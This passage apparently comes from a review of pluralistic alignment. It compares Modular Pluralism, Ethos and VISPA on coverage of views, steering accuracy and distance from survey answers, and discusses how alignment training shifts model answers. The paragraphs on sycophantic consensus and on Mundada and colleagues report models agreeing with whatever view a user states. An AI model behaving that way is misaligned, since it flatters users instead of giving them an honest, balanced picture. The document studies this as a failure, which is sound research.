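| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| JS distance | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

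For each group, total variation is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. This is the opposite failure from the car-free streets example, where the model was right about each group but wrong about the whole city, so neither test can replace the other.

Errors can also cancel across individual users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model's answers may match a population overall but stop being pluralistic once a user states an opinion. Suppose half of a model's users say they support a policy, half say they oppose it, and the model agrees with everyone. Its answers split 50/50, matching the population, but no user sees a different view.

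Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of change in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They split the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims, grouped similar claims, and measured how many of these groups a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed the user's belief. This is a before-and-after test, and the result resembles spillover because mentioning a belief isn't a request to hear only that side. The measured size of the effect depends on automatic matching between claims and answers. One of the paper's reviewers also noted that Reddit users are disproportionately male, and the area chair asked for evidence that higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism.

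### Modular Pluralism

A few systems aim at all three forms of pluralism. The best-known early one, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), surrounds a main model with six small community models. The researchers trained each community model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or social media. What happens next depends on the form of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, all six models comment on the question and the main model summarises their comments.
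- For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and uses it to answer.
- For distributional pluralism, the main model answers once with each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities using weights for the communities.

With ChatGPT as the main model, the system steered toward a given value on Value Kaleidoscope with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a prompt that asked for diverse values. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, the average JS distance from a country's answers fell from 0.435 to 0.316. In the Overton test, an entailment model, which checks whether one text implies another, found only 29% of the values that Value Kaleidoscope lists for each situation. The system's coverage averaged 68.5% higher than the baselines' in relative terms. This test can't show whether people feel represented,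 because GPT-4 wrote the list of values.

The best setup for one form of pluralism wasn't the best for another. ChatGPT with alignment training steered far better than the version without it (73.0% against 50.7%), but the version without it came closer to the survey answers (0.274 against 0.316).

### VISPA

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) replaces the community models with activation steering. It has steering directions for 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, cultural dimensions such as individualism, and moral theories such as utilitarianism. For each question, it picks the six most relevant values. A small Llama model, steered toward one value at a time, writes a comment for each, and a main model then uses the comments in roughly the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism.

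The table compares the two systems on samples from Modular Pluralism's own datasets, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. Ethos, the third system, prompts one model to play several personas.

| System | Values covered | Steering accuracy | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| Ethos | 30.0% | 37.7% | 0.38 |
| VISPA | 30.3% | 37.3% | 0.23 |

VISPA's clearest advantage is in matching distributions, but this doesn't prove that it captures what people think. Its six values aren't groups of people, so their average has no particular reason to match a population. Averaging several sets of probabilities does make the result less extreme, which would bring any overconfident model closer to a divided public. One of the datasets, MoralChoice, directly rewards less extreme answers, because its target for every ambiguous dilemma is an assumed 50/50 split. As a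 control, an evaluator could raise the plain model's sampling temperature until its answers are as spread out as VISPA's, then check whether VISPA still matches the target distributions better.

Zheng and colleagues also used *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions on which simple prompting had already covered more values than Modular Pluralism. VISPA had the highest coverage with five of the seven main models, and Ethos with the other two. With Llama 3 8B, for example, VISPA raised coverage from 18.9% to 30.7%. But in the steering test on VITAL's value questions, the same model's accuracy was 67.7% on its own and 52.6% with VISPA. Two Qwen models also steered better without VISPA. The two human judges found VISPA's answers more pluralistic than those of its rivals, but both judges were co-authors of the paper.

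### Whether steering changes the other two forms

Both systems run three separate procedures. Neither study measures how steering a model toward a value such as loyalty affects its coverage of views or its match with a population.

Modular Pluralism comes closest to testing for spillover when it changes the set of community models. Adding models for the cultures of different continents raised ChatGPT's coverage from 29.0% to 37.8% and its steering accuracy on values from 73.0% to 78.3%. It also slightly reduced the distance from international survey answers, from 0.316 to 0.300. But steering toward American groups got worse, with the error on OpinionQA rising from 0.35 to 0.47. In a separate test, adding a model for Asian or African culture brought answers 5% to 7% closer to surveys from those regions, and the researchers report that the match with unrelated communities didn't suffer. These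 results show that one change can help some forms of pluralism and harm another, but because the change was to the set of models, they don't show whether a steering request has similar effects.

The missing test would take little compute with VISPA's steering directions. An evaluator could ask the small steered model 100 open questions without steering and again under each of the 31 directions, which takes 32 × 100 = 3,200 answers, and score the coverage of each set. Asking survey questions under the same conditions would show how far each direction moves the model's answers from the population's.

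### What alignment training does to the match

Early evidence from Sorensen and colleagues in 2024 suggested that alignment training can make models match populations less well, and the theory of preference training gives a reason to expect this. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a model gives A 60% of the time before training. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, training raises this to 69% if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 1, and to 84% if the penalty is a third as strong. This increase occurs even if the annotators represent the population perfectly.

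*Modular Pluralism* includes a before-and-after comparison that partly supports the claim. The table shows JS distances from survey answers, with no community models involved.

| Country | ChatGPT before | ChatGPT after | Llama 2 13B before | Llama 2 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.329 | 0.408 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| Japan | 0.370 | 0.433 | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| Nigeria | 0.322 | 0.423 | 0.274 | 0.324 |
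| Average of all countries | 0.360 | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.322 |

ChatGPT moved further from every country listed in the paper. Llama's average barely changed, but it moved closer to Japan and further from Nigeria, so the average again obscured errors. The study also found that training made models more certain about moral choices, which helped when the right choice was clear and hurt when the dilemma was ambiguous.

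Later work suggests that some of the diversity lost between answers reappears within each answer. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025), alignment training mostly removes irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers that combine points the original model would have spread across several. A model that used to give each of three positions on car-free streets a third of the time might now give all three every time. Its answers vary less, but each user sees more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that the study only checked whether answers to simple yes-or-no questions included both sides, which is much easier than covering six views on gun control. Their own benchmark can't settle the matter because it didn't include models from before alignment training.

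Mundada and colleagues' results are less reassuring. According to their area chair's summary, preference training tends to make models more sycophantic and worse at judging how popular different views are. In the popularity test, models had to predict Reddit upvotes, so that result may not carry over to national surveys.

An evaluator can tell a harmless shift in answers from a loss of perspectives by asking each question twice, once as a single-choice survey item and once as an open question. If the survey answers match the population less closely but the open answers cover more views, the training has probably taught the model to combine perspectives. If the survey match worsens and the open answers also cover fewer views, the model has lost some perspectives.
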